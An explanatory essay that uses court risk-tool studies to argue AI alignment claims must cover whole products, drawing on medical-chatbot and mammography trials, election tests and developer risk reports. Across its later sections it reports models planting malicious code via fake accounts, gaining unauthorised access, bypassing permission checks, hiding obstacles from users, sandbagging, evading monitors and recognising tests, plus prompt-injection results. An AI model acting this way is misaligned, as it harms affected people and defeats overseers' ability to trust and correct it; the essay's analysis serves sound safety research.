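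The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including some used by police and courts. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for their own tendency to trust the output too much, and override the output. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most such systems, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026 in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". The Act goes further than the Loomis warnings because it puts duties on the developer as well as the user. But its oversight article does not expressly require evidence that overseers catch mistakes in practice, which Green would demand before an agency could use the system.

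## AI models tested alone and in use

Researchers have tested some recent AI models both alone and with people using them, as they have with bail tools. Members of the public using medical chatbots did far worse than the chatbots did alone. In a Swedish trial, radiologists found more cancers with AI than without it. In other cases, a model's own behaviour depended on the product it ran in, or may have depended on whether it recognised that it was being tested.

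These studies measured different things. Accuracy is whether a model's answers are right, safety is whether someone could come to harm, and alignment is whether the model behaves as its developers and users intend.

### Medical chatbots and the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot helps people decide what to do about a health problem at home. They used ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a bleed around the brain. Three doctors agreed on the right response to each scenario, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the agreed responses, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

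The researchers, most of them at Oxford, then randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Command R+ or Llama 3, which other researchers tried in place of the judge in Dane County. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and they mostly used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants chose a response to each scenario and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios to the models alone.

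| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Named a relevant condition** | | | |
| Model given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| **Chose the right response** | | | |
| Model given the full scenario | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant's final answer | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

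The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that up to about 48 percent of the control group's answers included one. The control group was also more likely to name the serious conditions that a doctor would want to rule out. Participants chose the right response 43 percent of the time overall, with no significant difference between the groups. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

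Much of the information was lost before the chatbot gave any advice. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 95 percent of cases when given the full scenario, but in only 69 percent when a participant described it. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message left out something important. Participants supplied more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16.

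Participants also often left a relevant condition out of their final answer after the chatbot had named it. The chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34 percent were right. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, of which 39 percent were right, so they did little better than picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions. The advice was sometimes inconsistent too. When two people described almost the same symptoms of a bleed around the brain, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

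The scoring may exaggerate the gap between the models and their users. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, so a model that listed several conditions had more chances to be right than a participant who listed one. This doesn't affect the comparison with the control group in the same way, since people wrote the answers in both groups.

The usual substitutes for a test with real people did not predict these results. The models mostly reached the pass mark on medical licensing questions about the same conditions, but in several cases a model scored above 80 percent on the questions while its users scored below 20 percent on the scenario. The researchers also had GPT-4o play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61 percent of the time, and they did well on different scenarios than real participants did. A developer who simulated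 judges to estimate their override rates could get similarly misleading results.

The study tested accuracy, and it bears on safety only indirectly because no participant was ill. The models are also old, since participants used them between August and October 2024. A current model might prompt users for missing symptoms and give fewer contradictory answers, which would reduce the first loss. The second loss depends more on how people choose among suggestions, though fewer wrong suggestions would reduce it too. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether real users would benefit.

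### Radiologists and mammograms

In standard breast cancer screening in Sweden, two radiologists read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared this with AI-supported screening. According to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them to check.

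The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by radiologists with AI or by two radiologists without it. Screening found 80.5 percent of cancers in the AI group and 73.8 percent in the other. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5 percent in both groups (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026), so finding more cancers did not lead to more false alarms. Radiologists with AI also had fewer mammograms to read.

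The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The rate with AI was 12 percent lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial did establish that screening with AI was not worse than standard screening by more than a margin set in advance.

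These rates amount to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. If the cancers missed at screening are the interval cancers, the detection rates imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without it. AI screening therefore found about 80 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared before the next screening. Some of the other additional cancers may have been slow-growing ones that the next screening would have caught, or that would never have harmed the woman. According to the trial's abstract, which France's Institut national du cancer reprints, the AI group also had fewer interval cancers with unfavourable characteristics, so the benefit probably wasn't confined to harmless cancers.

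The trial measured accuracy, and the interval cancers are some evidence about safety. It had no group whose mammograms only the AI read, so it can't show whether radiologists got as much out of the AI as they could have. It shows that radiologists working with the AI did better than the existing system, which is what a hospital most needs to know when deciding whether to adopt it.

Several differences may explain why this combination worked better than the medical chatbots. The AI received the whole image, so nobody had to work out which symptoms to mention. The radiologists had the expertise to judge the marked area themselves. Hospitals also changed their procedure so that the risk score determined how many people read each image. In that respect, the trial resembles New Jersey's bail reform, which changed the rules around the score, more than it resembles Dane County's printout.

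Expertise alone doesn't explain the result. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and the AI alone outperformed them in both cases. In another study they cite, a language model only slightly improved doctors' diagnoses, and the model alone again did best. A hospital can't assume that pairing a good doctor with a good model will produce good results.

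### Election questions and the developer interface

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, a nonprofit tested how well AI products answered voters' questions. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describe a study of about 152,000 answers from seven products, including ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. The questions came from Google's autocomplete suggestions and were about voting rules and the candidates in 63 close races.

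In an October sample, 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 percent could have misled a voter, for example by making them miss a deadline. The share of wrong or outdated answers was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that some of its safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, NPR reported in November 2026 in "AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters". Companies use this interface to connect Claude to their own software, so questions sent through it may bypass protections in Anthropic's consumer app. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes election safeguards that include directing people to accurate voting information.

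If the safeguards work, Claude should make fewer mistakes in the app than through the developer interface. The nonprofit told NPR that it got similar results on the web interface, which counts against Anthropic's explanation. A better test would be to ask the same questions in both settings on the same day and compare the error rates. Even if Anthropic is right, the results would matter to anyone using another company's product that uses Claude through the developer interface and has no election safeguards of its own.

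A second test found a similar error rate, although it used different questions. In ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box US elections* (2026), about 12 percent of answers to general questions in English were inaccurate or outdated, compared with 13.9 percent in the nonprofit's test. The ISD total was 29 percent when answers that were only incomplete or unclear were included.

Both tests measured the accuracy of answers, but not whether voters believed the answers or missed a deadline because of them. Answers may also depend on who is asking. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes a team of researchers studying this, who considered it too early for firm conclusions about accuracy or bias.

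### Instructions and safeguards that come with a product

Developers can also change a model's behaviour with written instructions that the user may never see. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in "Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol" that two new models did about as well as an earlier one on most of its alignment tests. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding product.

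Failing to tell users that part of the work they asked for couldn't be done is an alignment fault, because they would want to know. Codex includes instructions that reduce these omissions, so the same model can have a higher rate of them in another company's software. A test of the model without the instructions would overstate the problem for Codex users, while a test in Codex would understate it for users of products without similar instructions.

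Tests of models without their usual safeguards need similar care. In September 2026, OpenAI described an alignment test, based on an incident involving the AI model host Hugging Face, of whether a model keeps within its limits when a task is hard or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards used in its released products, overstepped in 48 percent of cases, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. The 48 percent figure is useful for comparing models but doesn't show how often customers would have seen the same behaviour with the safeguards on. Astra's result is encouraging, though a developer can more easily prevent a repeat of a known incident than a different kind of failure.

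### Models that recognise tests

A risk assessment tool gives a defendant the same score whether a researcher or a court clerk adds up the points, but an AI model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, a term that *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) traces to Needham and colleagues (2025).

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before release, found many signs that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considers whether it is being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one test, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. This does not show that the model was sure it was being tested, or that it behaved differently than it would in ordinary use.

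Whether models can tell tests from real use depends partly on the test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while acting as research assistants in a simulated AI company. The models performed near chance at distinguishing simulated ordinary tasks from real ones, but two could pick out the sabotage tests when asked. In later work that included Claude Mythos Preview, UK AISI found that every model it tested could reliably distinguish its test scenarios from real use when prompted.

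A model's recognition that it is being tested matters most if it changes what the model does. To check for this, Anthropic examines a model's internal activity during its alignment tests and scores how far awareness of a test shaped a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that the score passed Anthropic's threshold in 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. The essay argues that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

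A calculation with invented results shows why the size of the effect matters. Suppose testers see a fault in 10 of 1,000 runs, or 1 percent. If the model recognises the test in 430 runs and never shows the fault in those, all 10 faults occurred in the other 570 runs, a rate of 1.8 percent. If it recognises the test in 960 runs, the rate in the remaining 40 is 25 percent. In general:

rate when the model does not recognise the test = observed rate / (1 − s)

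Here, s is the share of runs in which the model recognises the test. The formula gives a worst case because it assumes recognition prevents the fault every time. If recognition makes no difference, the rate is still 1 percent. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that one outside evaluator has already declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

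Models can also mistake real use for a test. During a UK AISI test of hacking ability in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software maintained by real people outside the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a developer to approve the code.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often concluded, without good grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. Its belief that it was in a simulation is therefore a poor excuse for the attacks. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of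 an alignment failure even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Testers can cause this mistake themselves. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the models had been connected to the internet by mistake. They also lacked the cybersecurity safeguards of Anthropic's released models, as is standard in such tests. The cases raise questions about alignment and safety, but they don't show how often a released model would do the same for a customer.

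Models newer than Mythos 5 have behaved better in tests. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this is because of better training or greater awareness of being tested. Researchers could investigate by reducing that awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a 2025 study by Hua and colleagues, who altered a model's internal activity so that it behaved less as if it were in a test and more as it would in use. If a newer model still behaved well after such a change, that would be evidence for better training.

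## What the court studies imply for claims that an AI model is aligned

A developer's evidence that an AI model is aligned usually comes from tests of the model, much as early evidence for risk assessment tools came from tests of their scores. The court studies give reason to be careful about drawing conclusions from such tests. In New York City, a tool recommended release at nearly equal rates for Black and white defendants charged with violent felonies, but judges followed those recommendations much less often for Black defendants.

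The argument from cases like this to AI models has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Researchers have shown that one component of a system has a certain property.
2. The outcome people care about depends on the whole system.
3. Nobody has modelled or tested how the rest of the system affects that outcome.
4. Therefore, the evidence about the component doesn't establish the outcome unless someone adds evidence about the rest of the system.

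Going straight from the first premise to a claim about the outcome is the framing trap. The conclusion still leaves open a good outcome, since the rest of the system can also help, as Virginia's judges did when they softened their sentencing tool's effect on young defendants. A developer can also make the third premise false by testing the other components.

The parts of a bail system correspond roughly to the parts of an AI product.

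| Bail system | AI product |
|---|---|
| Score | The model's output, such as an answer or a piece of code |
| Table of recommendations | The instructions and safeguards the product adds to the model |
| Judge | The user, or the operator, meaning a company that builds the model into its own product |
| Court custom | Company practice, such as which conversations the developer monitors |

Any of these can change what happens while the model stays the same. In June 2026, Anthropic reported child-safety problems in its new model Claude Mythos 5, which it had largely dealt with by updating the instructions in its claude.ai app. Another company's product built on the same model would not automatically have those instructions. Company practice matters too. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop models from helping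 with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. The filters could not protect those chats, however well they performed in tests.

### When a safeguard makes a product less secure

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives an example of a product doing worse than its underlying model. The two products use the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. If a filter flags a request to Fable as related to hacking, most versions of Fable pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

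The security company Gray Swan built an automated attacker to test Fable on coding tasks. The attacker used prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a file or web page.

| Fable 5.1 on coding tasks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Requests the new model answered itself | 0 of 2,826 |
| All requests, including those passed to the older model | 57% |
| All requests, with extra detectors for prompt injection | 13% |

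The older model answered about 64 percent of requests, and every successful attack came through it. Attacks on the product without the extra detectors succeeded more than half the time, but someone who looked only at the new model's answers would have seen no successful attacks. A safeguard against misuse by hackers had increased a different danger.

These figures overstate the danger to ordinary customers because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios it used in the test and gave it 200 attempts at each. The new model's perfect record may also be partly due to which requests reached it, since the filters had removed those that looked most like hacking. In a separate Gray Swan test with a fixed set of attacks, the success rate was below 0.1 percent whichever model answered. The older model's effect on risk therefore depends on the attacker and the method of attack.

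Anthropic found a similar but smaller effect on alignment. Fable with its safeguards scored as slightly less aligned than Mythos alone, because the older models answered some requests that the new one would have refused.

### What recent alignment claims cover

In the same system card, Anthropic writes that its alignment testing "centers largely on the Mythos 5.1 model itself". It used a variety of instructions and supporting software, but did not focus on specific products such as the Claude app or Claude Code. The main finding was that Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. This finding compares models under test conditions and does not measure how often customers of a particular product will encounter a problem.

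The assessment also drew on records of real work inside Anthropic. Monitoring found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, or starting other agents with permission checks turned off, in fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs it covered. This evidence is closer to the court studies because it measures behaviour where people depend on the model. But those people work at an AI company and probably know more about the model's faults than most users do.

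In its risk reports, Anthropic makes a different claim, about catastrophic harm. It limited its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 to "threats caused largely by model actions" and left out cases in which people intend harm. In its April report on Claude Mythos Preview, it considered a model "with access to powerful affordances within an organization", such as the ability to change the organisation's software. A model could therefore be found low risk in these reports and still give poor medical advice or help a criminal write a convincing email.

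A model can become better aligned and more dangerous at the same time. *Section 4a*, a summary of the system card for Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic's view that the model was its best-aligned so far by a significant margin, yet probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. The model misbehaved less often but could do more damage when it did. Someone who knew only the alignment result could easily misjudge the risk.

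### Is alignment a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that most safety questions have no answer until someone specifies where and how people will use a model. Their main example is a phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The harm is in the linked page, which is never part of the model's input, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. They would put the main defences outside the model, such as in email scanners and lists of blocked websites.

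Narayanan and Kapoor's argument supports the parallel well when the danger is misuse, but less well for alignment. They say it applies "less strongly" to accidents and to models that exploit flaws in how they are scored, and that aligning models is not useless. If a coding assistant hides that it skipped a test, the fault doesn't depend on context it can't see, such as a web page. Context still matters in some alignment cases. Deleting a folder may be what one user wanted and a disaster for another, and the difference may lie in permissions that nobody gave the model.

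Researchers at Google DeepMind had already proposed a way to test more of the system. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three layers of testing. For misinformation, the first measures how often a model produces false statements, the second whether users believe them, and the third whether they damage public knowledge or trust in the media. The researchers call the first layer "critical, but insufficient". They borrow from safety engineering, which moved away from checking each part separately once engineers saw that accidents could come from how the parts interact. Most safety tests in 2023 stayed in the first layer. The medical chatbot study by Bean and colleagues, in which people did much worse than the models alone, is a good example of the second.

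A third version of the argument concerns what designers leave out. De Troya and colleagues define a misabstraction as a simplified description that omits something critical and so causes trouble when people use the result in its real setting. To find one, an analyst identifies:

- the part of the system under study
- the fact left out
- the resulting mismatch between design and use
- the limitation this creates
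- its consequences

They applied this method to a Dutch public employment agency's specification for software to match jobseekers with vacancies. The agency wanted better matches but set no measure of their quality, so a supplier could meet the specification with software that gave poor recommendations or served some groups worse than others.

The method also applies to Fable. Tests of the new model alone leave out the older model that answers flagged requests, so they miss attacks that succeed only through it, and customers could face such attacks. But the method is better at finding omissions than at showing which ones matter. Every test leaves something out, and de Troya and colleagues could not check whether the omissions they found caused harm, because the Dutch agency had not yet built its system.

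One objection is that the courts are a poor guide to AI alignment because a risk score has no aims, while a model with bad aims is dangerous wherever people use it. On this view, a developer should first make sure that the model doesn't aim to deceive or harm people, since good instructions and careful users may not contain a capable model that does.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives this objection some support. It distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which would affect a model's behaviour very broadly, from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It judges that safeguards are "likely" to prevent catastrophe from unknown context-dependent misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent it if the misalignment is pervasive. These are judgments, not measured rates, but the difference makes sense because checks that work most of the time can catch an occasional fault,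 while a model that is always looking for a way round them has many more chances to find one.

Experiments also show that models can do serious harm without anyone asking for it. In simulations reported in 2026, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues found that AI agents secretly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. Some agents also helped users commit fraud. The researchers designed these situations to provoke failures, so the results don't show how often agents do this in ordinary work, but they do make it harder to blame every failure on the user.

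Alignment tests of the model matter, as the objection says. The argument from the courts is only that they are not enough. A safe result doesn't require a well-aligned model in every setting, since a badly aligned model that can only suggest titles for a photo album could do little harm. But as models gain abilities and access, the safeguards around them have to prevent more harm, and relying on those safeguards alone becomes less sensible.

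O'Keefe takes this middle position in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. He thinks some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that general rules excluding either are unhelpful. The security incidents that Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) fit his view. Anthropic attributes them to a failure of operational security and to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task. In the cases where a faulty setup connected the models to the internet, either a correct setup or a more cautious model could have prevented the harm.

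There is still disagreement about how far a model's good behaviour carries over from one setting to another. If a model were equally honest in every product, for example, a developer could learn a lot about its honesty from tests in a few settings. A risk score calibrated in one county may not be calibrated in another, because the same score can correspond to a different rate of missed hearings there. The evidence on AI models is mixed. Instructions in OpenAI's coding product substantially reduced some omissions, so at least some faults depend on the setting. But we can infer little from this about whether a deeper aim, such as avoiding human control, would vary in the same way.

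### How an AI model differs from a bail score

A risk score has no effect until a judge or another official acts on it, but an AI agent can act on its own. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and getting around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. The company says the cases found so far had minimal effects.

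This difference weakens the parallel in one respect, because most of the court results depend on judges' overrides. If nobody reviews an agent's actions, no override can change the outcome. Testing the agent is then like testing a court that applies every recommendation automatically, and the test is better evidence of what will happen. But the agent's permissions and connections still partly determine the effect of its actions, as judges did with the algorithm's recommendations. A command that is harmless in a closed test can be a crime on the open internet, and if someone has connected the agent to the wrong network, there may be no reviewer to stop it.

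The parallel is also weaker because fairness and alignment are different kinds of property. A racial disparity is a difference between groups across many decisions, so nobody can see it in a single bail decision. Kentucky's statewide gap, for example, came largely from differences between rural and urban judges. But one transcript in which a model secretly sabotages its user's code can be strong evidence of misalignment. The arithmetic of base rates and overrides therefore doesn't transfer directly to alignment.

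Some alignment failures can be detected only by comparing many cases. Anthropic considers one called diffuse sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does slightly worse work across many tasks. Suppose a model succeeds on 80 percent of ordinary tasks but 76 percent of tasks meant to improve the monitoring of AI. No single failure would look suspicious, since the model also fails one ordinary task in five. Researchers would have to compare many tasks of equal difficulty, much as researchers studying courts compare defendants with equal risk scores.

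The possibility that AI models recognise tests makes the argument stronger. The essay by cheema calls it "evaluation invariance" when a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. Risk scores have this property automatically, so the first premise was fairly secure in the court studies, but the promised outcomes still mostly did not occur. With AI models, developers have to establish the first premise too. Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

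Finally, an AI model serves far more settings than any bail tool. Selbst and colleagues warn of a portability trap, in which designers reuse a tool in a new setting where it misleads or does harm. They note that even two court districts may have different concerns about fairness. An AI model may run in thousands of products, and even its developer may sell it in more than one form. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the company's newest pair as one model with different safeguards.

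A small share of those settings can account for most of the harm. The overall fault rate is the fault rate in each setting multiplied by that setting's share of use, added up:

overall rate = (share₁ × rate₁) + (share₂ × rate₂) + …

Suppose a developer tests settings that make up 95 percent of use and finds faults in 1 in 10,000 sessions. In the other 5 percent, which nobody has tested, the rate is 1 in 100. The overall rate is then about 6 in 10,000, six times the tested rate, and 84 percent of all faults occur in the untested settings.

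Variety in the settings where a model is used strengthens the case for testing whole systems, but it also means more tests are needed. If testers see no faults in n independent sessions, they can be about 95 percent confident that the true fault rate is below 3/n. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 sessions without a fault, and doing this for each of 1,000 settings takes about 3 million. A developer could automate that many sessions, but could not easily recruit people for them. Bean and colleagues needed more than a thousand participants to test three chatbots.

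Developers can search enormous numbers of records quickly, which gives them one advantage over courts. After the security incidents, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training, for signs that a model had reached the internet. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four because it left out some of the relevant records. A developer could search customers' sessions in a similar way where privacy rules allow it. But a transcript shows only what happened in the conversation, so it wouldn't show, for example, whether someone followed bad medical advice after closing the app.

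### What a claim about alignment should state

These differences make a full trial of every product too much to demand before anyone calls a model aligned, but it is reasonable to ask a developer what the evidence covers. A well-scoped claim would state the setting, the users, the overrides permitted, the outcome measured and when the claim expires. Overrides here include any power to change the model's instructions, turn off a safeguard or approve an action the model would otherwise not take.

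The nearest existing documents are safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic's risk reports share much of this form. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the company's models as of summer 2025 posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of autonomous actions that contribute substantially to a catastrophe. The report has a section on the scope of its conclusions (Anthropic, 2025). The August 2026 report divides its argument into eight numbered claims, several of which have subclaims. The table compares the August 2026 report with an invented claim about a coding assistant.

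| | Invented claim | Anthropic's August 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | One coding product, with a named model, instructions and safeguards | Mainly use inside Anthropic, with a separate claim about use outside it |
| Users | Professional programmers | Mainly Anthropic's staff |
| Permitted overrides | Users may approve changes to live software but can't turn off monitoring | Describes monitoring, code reviews and measures that block some actions |
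| Outcome | The assistant leaves work undone without reporting it in fewer than 1 in 1,000 sessions | Catastrophic harm from misalignment, with the risk judged "low" |
| Expiry | 1 March 2027, or any earlier change to the model, instructions or safeguards | Covers the period to 15 July 2026, with later updates |

The invented claim is much narrower, but a customer could check it by examining a few thousand sessions. Nobody can check a claim about catastrophe that way, because even one catastrophe would be unacceptable, and the fact that none has happened so far is weak evidence. Anthropic therefore has to argue from other evidence, such as how well its models can hide what they are doing.

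Some of that argument already accounts for the surrounding system. Anthropic tested how often Mythos 5.1 could complete a hidden task without being caught by a monitor, another Claude model. Without written reasoning, Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22 percent of the time against the current monitor. The older Mythos Preview had succeeded 15 percent of the time against the weaker monitor in use when Anthropic assessed it. With reasoning turned on, the new model's rate was 13.9 percent, slightly below the older model's. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not significantly more able to undermine its oversight. That conclusion applies to the model and monitor together, so Anthropic would need to reassess it after changing either one.

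The report's argument is harder to assess where it combines several weaker claims. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that it has failed to notice severe, pervasive misalignment. It bases this on four claims, two worded as "unlikely" and two as "somewhat unlikely". Four independent reasons could justify the stronger conclusion, but these may share a weakness. For instance, if a model can recognise tests and behave well in them, both the alignment assessment and past experience with similar models could be misleading.

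Outside review could expose such problems, if reviewers can see enough. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, was based only on the Risk Report's text. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. A review like this can find gaps in the reasoning, but it can't establish whether the safeguards run as described. For that, reviewers would need the company's records, just as researchers needed court records to learn how often judges followed a recommendation.

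Anthropic handles expiry better than most developers of bail tools have. It publishes a risk report every three to six months and, between reports, revises the argument for new models in their system cards. According to the September card, the alignment evidence for Mythos 5.1 was somewhat weaker than for Mythos 5 because staff had used 5.1 less. Commenting on the next card in November, Mowshowitz (2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*) tentatively agreed that the risk from misalignment was still low.

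A claim should also expire when someone changes the system around the model. When New Jersey's attorney general lowered the PSA score at which police could seek a warrant, any earlier forecast of how many people would go to jail under the tool became outdated, even though the formula had not changed.
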